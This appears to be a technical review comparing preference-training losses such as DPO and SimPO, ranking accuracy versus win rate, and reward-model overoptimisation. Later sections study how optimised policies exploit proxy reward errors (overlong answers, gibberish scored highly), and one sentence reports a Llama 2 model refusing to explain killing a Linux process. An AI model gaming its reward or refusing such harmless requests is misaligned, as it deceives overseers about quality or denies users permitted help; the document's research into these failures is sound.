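Scoring responses by their average log-probability per token may not define a probability distribution over them. Suppose a model writes A, writes B or stops at each step, each with probability 1/3. If stopping counts as a token, there are $2^{m-1}$ possible responses of $m$ tokens. Each has an average log-probability of $\log(1/3)$, which exponentiates to a score of 1/3. The total score of all responses of a given length therefore doubles with each extra token, and the sum over all lengths is infinite, so no rescaling can turn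 these scores into probabilities. A limit of 20 tokens would make rescaling possible, but about half of the responses drawn from the resulting distribution would be exactly 20 tokens long, while the model's own samples average three.

In practice, language models normalise one token at a time, which avoids sums over all possible texts (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). A length-normalised score loses this advantage, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues said in their study of preference rankings that it was unclear how to sample from one.

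### Ranking two responses and writing a good one

The choice between average and total changes how badly preference-trained models seem to have learned their preferences. Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. They also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve for four of these models.

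| Model | By average: actual | Ideal | By total: actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The ideal figures are medians over a range of $\beta$. The shortfall, which Chen and colleagues call the alignment gap, ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. When responses are ranked by total probability, which governs plain sampling, all four models do worse than chance. Length probably explains much of this, since raters usually prefer the longer response and longer responses have lower total probabilities.

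A model with low ranking accuracy can still produce good output, because ranking accuracy only concerns pairs of stored responses that the model may almost never write. Ranking can also improve while output gets worse. Suppose training raises the probability of a preferred response from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of the rejected one from 0.02 to 0.01, which puts the pair in the right order. The same update also moves 30% of the model's probability to a kind of bad response that is missing from the data. If those bad responses beat a baseline model 10% of the time and all other responses beat it 50% of the time, the win rate falls from 50% to 38%.

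Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that only one family of measures avoids this problem. They set two requirements. When the model and the baseline each have only one possible response, the measure must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's. It must also weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, including how often the model generates each response. Any measure that meets both has the form

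$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_0$ is the baseline's distribution over responses and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves its input unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy and the DPO loss on stored pairs both fail the second requirement. Collecting fresh pairs from the model fixes that, but the DPO loss can still improve while the win rate falls, because it rewards the model for predicting the raters' choices accurately rather than for writing what they prefer.

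This helps explain why ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the trained model is close to the reference model, then diverge as it moves away. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in Pythia both during DPO training and across versions of the loss that gave the reference model more or less influence. The loss on test data was still falling when the win rate began to drop, so this was not ordinary overfitting. They suspect that pushing the two stored responses further apart eventually damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

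He and colleagues found a similar split with DPO's implicit reward, using the same Anthropic comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its implicit reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate peaked and then fell. They also trained a model with their own method, which adds the model's own samples to DPO, and used the implicit reward to rank pairs of the model's current responses during training. Agreement with GPT-5.2's judgements fell from 60.3% early in training to 54.6% at the end. A score can therefore get better at ranking stored responses and still be little better than chance at ranking the responses that users would see. Win rate may fall only slightly if training stops in time. In one DPO run, it fell from 84.7% to 84.4%.

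### The first few tokens

The average also gives every token equal weight, which was Xiao and colleagues' objection to SimPO. Suppose two responses are each 500 tokens long, and the first has a log-probability 2 higher than the second on each of the first five tokens and the same log-probability on the rest. Their averages differ by 0.02, so SimPO with $\beta=2$ gives a reward difference of 0.04. Yet the model is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce the first response's opening five tokens as the second's.

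Xiao and colleagues call the broader mismatch between these losses and generation the reward-generation gap. Models are most uncertain at the start of a response. To see how much the opening matters, the researchers cut 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses at various points, had a model complete them, and scored the completed responses with a reward model. The difference in quality appeared early and then levelled off.

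The proposed remedy, POET (Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training), cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | With POET | Llama-3-Base | With POET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 24.7 | 16.9 | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 20.0 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 33.8 |

POET also improves SimPO, so removing the reference model had not removed every mismatch. On Mistral-Base, DPO with POET slightly overtakes SimPO with POET. In a separate safety test, POET raised a DPO-trained Mistral model's share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1%. This fits the explanation, since the first few words often determine whether a model refuses a harmful request.

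Other comparisons make the explanation less certain. SamPO also counts the same number of tokens from each response in a pair, but chooses them at random instead of from the start. It raised DPO's score on Mistral-Base to 22.4, so most of POET's benefit for DPO could come from equal length. It did not help SimPO, which already divides by length. D²PO gives early tokens more weight directly, but it raised DPO's score only to 15.1 and lowered SimPO's to 12.5. Its weights may shrink too fast, since tokens after the 200th hardly count.

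Cutting responses short can also remove the part that made raters prefer one of them. In a test where the original preference still held in 93.8% of pairs, POET lowered SimPO's score by 2.8 points. In two other tests, where it held in at least 98.5% of pairs, POET raised the score by 2 to 3 points. Xiao and colleagues accept that POET may not suit mathematical reasoning, where the final answer can decide which response is better.

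### Good answers that are rarely said

Even a perfect sampler should often give a correct answer a low probability. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both answer the same medical question, but most people use the first. Someone who asks for an example of a noble gas will hear "helium" far more often than "oganesson". Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that likelihood does not separate whether an answer is correct from how common its wording is.

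They derive a correction by imagining a rational agent that can both answer questions and judge answers. Let $p_V$ be the probability it gives to answer $y$ being correct, $p_G$ the probability that it produces $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}$ the probability that it produces $y$ when asked for an incorrect one. Then

$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}=\frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r$$

The factor $r$ compares how readily the agent says $y$ when it believes $y$ is wrong with how readily it says $y$ when it believes $y$ is right. If how common the wording is affects both equally, $r$ is about 1, and $\log p_G-\log p_{G'}$ measures correctness. Suppose a model asked for a noble gas outputs "oganesson" with probability 0.002 and "oxygen" with probability 0.01. Asked for a gas that is not noble, it outputs "oganesson" with probability 0.0001 and "oxygen" with probability 0.4. Oxygen has the higher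 raw likelihood as an answer to the first question, but the ratio $p_G/p_{G'}$ is 20 for oganesson and 0.025 for oxygen.

A version that needs less computation divides by the probability of the answer with no prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues tested both on a collection of correct and incorrect Python programs, in which some of the correct ones had unusual upper-case variable names. With no training, Gemma 4 31B scored a correct program above an incorrect one 65.7% of the time using raw likelihood and 72.9% using this correction. Their training method, FLORA, uses the model's own judgements to teach it to rank answers by the corrected score. This raised the figure to 94.2%, compared with 87.9% when the correction was left out of training.

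These results concern how a model scores answers it is given, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves greedy output. Still, the results are another reason not to treat every misordered preference pair as a fault, and they weaken the case for removing DPO's reference model. DPO's implicit reward, unlike SimPO's, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, which may partly correct for common wording in a similar way.

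### Which matching claims survive

As DPO's critics say, a deployed model does not use DPO's implicit reward to generate text. It doesn't use SimPO's average log-probability either, except in systems that use that average to choose among finished candidates. Under plain sampling, the closest match would be the total log-probability, which is what SimPO uses without length normalisation. In the Mistral tests, this variant did no better than DPO and worse than full SimPO. Length normalisation may therefore work well as a surrogate, but its success can't come from matching the probabilities used in sampling.

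The claims that hold up best are about averages over the model's outputs, such as RLHF's expected reward, the win rate, or the success rate of best-of-N. A sampler draws responses without ranking them, so the quality of a deployed system depends on how good the responses are and how often each one occurs. The average in training matches the average in deployment exactly only if both use the same decoding settings.

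The right quantity can also be hard to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia with a form of RLHF on the Anthropic comparisons and got win rates between 55% and 70%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. They then replaced the learned reward model with the judge used in the final test, so that training and testing used the same preferences, but the win rates fell to between 42% and 55%. Across all their variants, how far training reduced the loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

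## Whether matching caused the reported gains

Meng and colleagues present two of SimPO's changes to DPO, removing the reference model and normalising for length, as bringing training closer to generation. But sampling does not use the average log-probability per token, so when a deployed model samples, only removing the reference model can count as matching. SimPO's higher scores could instead come from length normalisation or the margin. To test whether matching caused them, an experimenter would train with and without the reference model and keep the length normalisation, margin, data and tuning effort the same.

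The key comparison is with length-normalised DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each response's implicit reward by its length:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{LN}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

This is SimPO's loss with a separate margin for each pair in place of the constant $\gamma$:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}=\beta\left(\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

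Length-normalised DPO has the same mismatch as ordinary DPO. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −0.8, and training moves these to −0.95 and −0.85. With $\beta=2$, the preferred response's reward is now 0.2 higher, although the policy still gives it the lower average log-probability. Length-normalised DPO should therefore also perform worse than SimPO if this mismatch explains DPO's weaker results, but should perform about as well as SimPO if the problem is length.

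### Adding SimPO's features to DPO

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO in one set of runs and a margin in another, but never both. Together with their earlier tests of SimPO, these runs give four pairs of losses that differ only in whether they use a reference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Setup | Other features of the loss | With reference model | Without | Change |
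|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | Length normalisation, no margin | 21.0 | 16.8 | −4.2 |
| Mistral-Base | Margin, no length normalisation | 15.2 | 11.9 | −3.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Length normalisation, no margin | 21.7 | 30.9 | +9.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Margin, no length normalisation | 23.0 | 19.1 | −3.9 |

Removing the reference model lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score in three of the four comparisons. On Arena-Hard, it lowered both Mistral-Base scores and raised both Mistral-Instruct scores. The two comparisons without length normalisation come closest to testing matching directly, because removing the reference model there leaves the total log-probability, which governs plain sampling. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell in both.

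On Mistral-Base, length normalisation alone raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0, which is 5.9 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over standard DPO. Removing the reference model then lowered the score by 4.2 points, and adding SimPO's margin raised it by 4.7. The reference model may have supplied a useful margin for each pair, which SimPO's constant margin then replaced.

The same steps on Mistral-Instruct give a different result. Length normalisation lowered DPO's score by 5.1 points, removing the reference model raised it by 9.2, and adding the margin raised it by 1.2. Meng and colleagues point out that the Mistral-Base data had a strong length bias, whereas the preferred and rejected responses for Mistral-Instruct were similar in length. This explains why normalisation would not help on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowered the score.

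The 9.2-point gain is the best evidence in these experiments for removing the reference model. However, it comes from comparing single training runs, and Meng and colleagues do not report how they tuned the modified versions of DPO. Tuning could matter a lot, because a length-normalised loss needs a much larger $\beta$.

### Comparisons with more tuning

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned all three losses on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. They trained on one set of safety and helpfulness data and tested on prompts from another, using a separate reward model as the judge. The table compares each method's best run.

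| Measure | DPO | Length-normalised DPO, relative to DPO | SimPO, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |
| Response length in tokens | 119.8 | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | −26.0% | −20.7% |

The percentages are relative, so SimPO's win rate against the starting model was about 63.7%. In direct comparisons, SimPO did slightly better than length-normalised DPO, winning 51.1% of the time and losing 46.4%. But SimPO was tuned over 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, compared with six values of $\beta$ for length-normalised DPO and five for DPO. The best of many runs tends to look better than the best of a few, even when the methods are equally good.

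Both length-normalised methods were easier to tune than DPO. At the best settings, DPO beat SimPO in 47.5% of direct comparisons. When each method used a setting from the 75th percentile of its runs, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. A developer with time for only a few runs could therefore see a larger advantage for SimPO than it has at the best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO for this reason, but they would choose length-normalised DPO when staying close to the original model matters.

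*Tülu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, also compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO. Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting checkpoint, and the final recipe used it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reference model is DPO's main problem, because length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model, while SimPO drops it and did worse than the starting checkpoint.

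### Comparing pairs or scoring responses separately

Whether a preference loss is pairwise or pointwise may matter more than the reference model, and this choice has no counterpart in deployment. DPO and SimPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Pointwise losses push the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down separately. A pairwise loss treats scores of 5 and 3 exactly like 1 and −1, since the gap is 2 in both cases. A pointwise loss will keep pushing the 3 down, even though the responses are already in the right order.

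Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared four pairwise losses with four pointwise losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave every method the same supervised starting point and tried at least six values of $\beta$, usually with several learning rates. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise losses between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the grouping made no difference, all four pairwise losses would score above all four pointwise losses only once in 70 times. They also did so with Mistral 7B.

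SimPO had the highest of these Arena-Hard scores at 21.5%, compared with 19.0% for DPO, but their confidence intervals overlap. DPO scored higher on mathematics problems, which are graded by a checker instead of the judge. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Loss | Type | Reference model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 30.2 | 32.8 |
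| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| AlphaPO | Pairwise | No | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| AlphaPO | Pointwise | No | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 29.4 | 31.0 |

ORPO scores a response by its odds, $p/(1-p)$, with $p$ normalised for length, and AlphaPO uses a reshaped version of SimPO's reward. The cleanest comparison is between the two AlphaPO rows, which use the same score and differ only in how the loss uses it. The pairwise version was 2.4 points better on the larger model and 0.2 points better on the smaller one. DPO and ORPO were nearly tied on the larger model, although only DPO uses a reference model.

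Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together. This would matter most for tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy summarisation task, the difference nearly disappeared, and seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

This study does not isolate the effect of the reference model either, because its version of SimPO was length-normalised and its version of DPO was not. SimPO therefore had two possible advantages over DPO, length normalisation and the absence of a reference model, but it still did worse in mathematics after tuning. DPO also did better than SimPO when the supervised stage used only 1% to 5% of the usual data. Meng and colleagues had suggested that staying close to a weak reference model might do harm, but here the methods that used a reference model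 did better after limited supervised training.

### Last at 1.5 billion parameters, first at 7 billion

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Li trained the model five times with each method and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DPO averaged 49.8%. After correcting for the 19 comparisons, Li found that no method was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

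The null result is limited evidence against a useful improvement. Five runs per method could easily miss one, because DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. ORPO scored 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO, but still failed the corrected test. The 20 losses also did not include length-normalised DPO.

Among the reference-free methods, ORPO ranked first and CPO sixth, while AlphaPO and SimPO ranked last. In their usual forms, ORPO and CPO include a supervised term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses, and the other two do not. Some kind of anchor, either a reference model or a supervised term, may therefore have been important in this experiment.

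SimPO's settings are a more serious problem. Li describes them as published defaults, but the appendix gives $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and three passes through the data. Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 in their main experiments, with a single pass. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen2.5 models, the best value of $\beta$ was 20, the highest they tried.

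Such a small $\beta$ gives SimPO a practically unreachable target. The preferred response meets the margin when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by at least $\gamma/\beta$. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues' settings required a difference of 0.8, which makes the preferred response's typical token about 2.2 times as probable as the rejected response's. Li's settings required a difference of 5, which makes it about 148 times as probable. Since no probability can exceed 1, the rejected response's typical token would need a probability below 0.7%, even if the model were certain of every token in the preferred response.

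The loss therefore hardly eases off as the model learns. A pair's weight in the next update is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead in average log-probability:

| Lead per token | Weight with $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1.6$ | Weight with $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$, but the optimiser rescales updates and largely cancels a constant factor. With Li's settings, SimPO makes almost equally strong updates on pairs it has already learned, for three passes, with no reference model to limit how far the trained model drifts. Li did not run SimPO at a more usual $\beta$, so we don't know how much of the 11.5-point deficit would remain. The result is evidence against SimPO with these settings, but only weak evidence about the effect of removing the reference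 model.

At 7 billion parameters, with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, SimPO scored highest on GSM8K, at 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but at 3 billion parameters SimPO scored 6.9% with or without LoRA.

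Much of SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters came from the format of its answers. The main scores count only answers in the required form. Under a looser rule that accepts other forms, SimPO would score about 80.9% (4.9 points lower) and the supervised model about 80.3% (3.9 points higher), which would remove nearly all of the 9.4-point gap between them.

SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is also within the variation that Li saw between DPO runs on smaller models. A software fault had made runs of the offline methods identical when they should have differed, and after fixing it Li repeated the runs only on the smaller models. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark and found DPO ahead of SimPO, 83.0% to 78.9%. They started from a different version of the model and sampled answers instead of decoding greedily, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other,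 but SimPO's first place at this size is not a stable finding.

### Online and offline training

Online training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated, matches deployment better than offline training on stored responses. In Li's experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the online method SGRPO, a version of GRPO, scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on GSM8K.

| Method, 1.5 billion parameters | Training responses | GSM8K | MATH |
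|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | Generated during training | 58.0 | 26.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference solutions | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| DPO | Stored, generated by the model earlier | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| SimPO | Stored, generated by the model earlier | 38.7 | 26.7 |

The source of the prefixes does not explain this order. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions the model had not written beat DPO, whose pairs came from the model's own attempts. Two other online methods trained on fresh responses, as SGRPO did, but performed much worse. GSPO, which applies its correction to whole responses instead of tokens, reached 39.6% after one pass, and CISPO reached only 5.2%.

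The gap also depended on the task and the model. On the harder MATH benchmark, SGRPO and DPO were practically tied. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K, perhaps because such a small model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. Li did no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, SGRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning.

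The quality of the reward may matter more than when the responses were generated. Ahrabian and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which PPO, which is online, outperformed DPO by only about 1% on average when both used the same data. With a better reward model, the gap was about 10%.

Recent training recipes often change several of these things at once. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters that scores 94% on the 2026 AIME competition. Its post-training combines distillation from filtered solutions, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reinforcement learning stage trains on the model's own outputs, but it also adds an answer checker and new problems, so we can't tell from the final score how much the matched prefixes contributed.

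### How much of SimPO's lead is left for matching

A newer experiment comes close to the comparison that Meng and colleagues left out. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, added the same penalty to both DPO and SimPO, and also divided DPO's log-probabilities by length. Let $\bar\pi$ be a response's probability after length normalisation, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The penalty is

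$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. It keeps the combined probability of the two responses close to its starting value, so that training does not shift probability to responses outside the data. The modified methods are called N-DPO and N-SimPO. Both normalise for length and both have the penalty, but only N-DPO has a reference model in its reward, and only N-SimPO has SimPO's margin.

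| Model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead | N-DPO | N-SimPO | N-SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 26.3 | +2.7 | 25.5 | 26.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.7 | +5.0 | 25.0 | 25.5 | +0.6 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 5.2 | −3.8 | 9.9 | 8.7 | −1.2 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the leads calculated before rounding. The differences between the methods shrank on all three models, including OLMo, where DPO had been ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the penalty brings a reference model back into N-SimPO and slightly lowered its score on the first two models. Ordinary SimPO still leads N-DPO by 0.9 points on Mistral and 1.8 on Llama, about a third of its original lead over DPO in each case.

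In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base experiment, adding length normalisation to DPO cut SimPO's lead from 6.4 points to 0.5, or 8% of the original. Judging from these three setups, removing the reference model and adding a margin together probably account for between a tenth and a third of SimPO's lead. Matching can explain only part of that share, because nothing in deployment corresponds to the margin. SimPO had no lead on OLMo.

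Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Instruct experiment is the exception, because length normalisation made DPO worse there and removing the reference model could account for all of SimPO's 5.3-point lead. Im and colleagues also used an instruction-tuned Mistral model and found a much smaller unexplained gap, but they trained on UltraFeedback's stored responses, whereas Meng and colleagues generated new ones from the model. Repeating the Mistral-Instruct experiment with a version of DPO that has both length normalisation and a margin, and is tuned as thoroughly as SimPO, could settle whether removing the reference model caused the lead.

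## What happens when the matched quantity is optimised hard

SimPO drops the reference model because deployment doesn't use it. RLHF keeps one in its KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. A developer who removes everything from training that deployment doesn't use also removes this protection.

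### Why the errors grow

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several ways a reward model can mislead. The mildest is noise. Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

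Something else has to go wrong for quality to fall while the score rises. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the length at which that rule holds. Gao and colleagues expect such errors to be the main cause of the falls in quality they measured.

The KL penalty targets these errors by lowering the reward for responses that the reference model would hardly ever write. This is in one respect a form of matching, because it keeps the policy's responses similar to the ones the reward model learned from.

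### How far a policy can safely move

Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its judgements on up to 90,000 pairs of responses. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward was close to

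$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its errors offset the gains. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) The values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-N, whose KL divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The gain peaks at 1 when $d=2$, or about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples it falls to 0.66, even though the chosen response has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it still held with 60,000.

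Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. The KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. On this evidence, a developer needs to limit how far the policy moves, but could do so without a KL penalty.

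How far is too far depends on the amount of preference data, and the 2022 work found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

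$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $p=1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the useful budget from 7.6 to 14.5, but raises the limit on the gain by only 38%.

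Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of stored samples, and did not train a policy.

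### A better match between reward and policy

Lambert and Calandra argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that RLHF has an objective mismatch, a term they take from work on agents that learn a model of their environment. These agents train the model to predict accurately but use it to choose actions, and more accurate predictions don't guarantee better actions. In RLHF, the reward model, the policy and the evaluation can be mismatched in a similar way. For example, a reward model can predict raters' choices well and still be a poor target for optimisation. They mention a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it treated the request as violent.

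Lambert and Calandra accept that DPO reduces one of the mismatches by tying the reward to the policy, but they still see problems in the choice of preference data and in the evaluation. Later evidence supports them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates under DPO and related methods follow the same formula as those under reinforcement learning, although these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

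### SimPO's objective without stored responses

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, by Çağatan and Akgün, tests what happens when training has no reference model at all. It first derives the core of SimPO from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for doing so. The derivation then follows DPO's:

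1. The best policy is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\exp\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)/Z(x)$.
2. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$.
3. In the Bradley-Terry model, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, which leaves the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$.

This loss compares total log-probabilities, which is the closest match to plain sampling. Length normalisation and the margin do not follow from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün call them practical additions.

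If responses have a maximum length, the entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that considers every possible text equally likely. Suppose the earlier example with responses A and B also has a response C, which is gibberish that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. With both $\alpha$ and the strength of the KL penalty set to 1, the best policies are:

| Response | Reference model | Reward model's score | Best policy with KL penalty | Best policy with entropy bonus |
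|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 60% | 4% |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 11% |
| C (gibberish) | 0.000001 | 3 | 0.0015% | 84% |

The reference model almost rules out C because it gives C a very low probability. Unlike the reference model, the entropy bonus contains no information about which texts are sensible.

Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The models generated new summaries throughout training, and a learned reward model scored them. One version used a KL penalty and the other used an entropy bonus divided by the summary's length, so that the policy couldn't increase its bonus just by writing more. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

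| Model | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ and better than at the start |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$, and no better than at the start |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimised | Stable at $10^{-7}$ |

The entropy bonus was not the reason some runs with it were stable, since the 1B model did about as well at $10^{-7}$ without it. The bonus tended to rise as overoptimisation set in, but it fell in stable runs.

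The proposed explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus does not pull it back, and can reward further drift because it is larger for less likely responses. In the entropy runs, the changes from one update to the next kept growing. For the 2.8B model, this continued even under a very tight limit on how much each update could change the policy.

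A further test reversed the sign of the entropy term, so training rewarded the 1B model for concentrating its probability. This prevented overoptimisation at $10^{-6}$ and gave win rates competitive with those from the KL penalty. At 2.8B, no setting of the reversed term gave a stable improvement. The entropy bonus therefore seems to contribute to the failure in the smallest model, but reversing it does not work at every model size.

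Each configuration was run only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst could partly be chance. All six entropy bonus sizes failed at 2.8B, so a single unlucky run is a less likely explanation. The experiments also cover only one easy task and one model family. They are good evidence that an entropy bonus cannot replace the KL penalty in this setting, but weaker evidence that every online method needs a reference model.

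### Why it can still work offline

SimPO has the same core objective and often works well, partly because it learns from stored pairs. In online training, the policy can generate a response that the reward model overrates and then learn to produce more like it. SimPO doesn't score new responses during training, so this loop can't start, although training can still make responses outside the data more likely.

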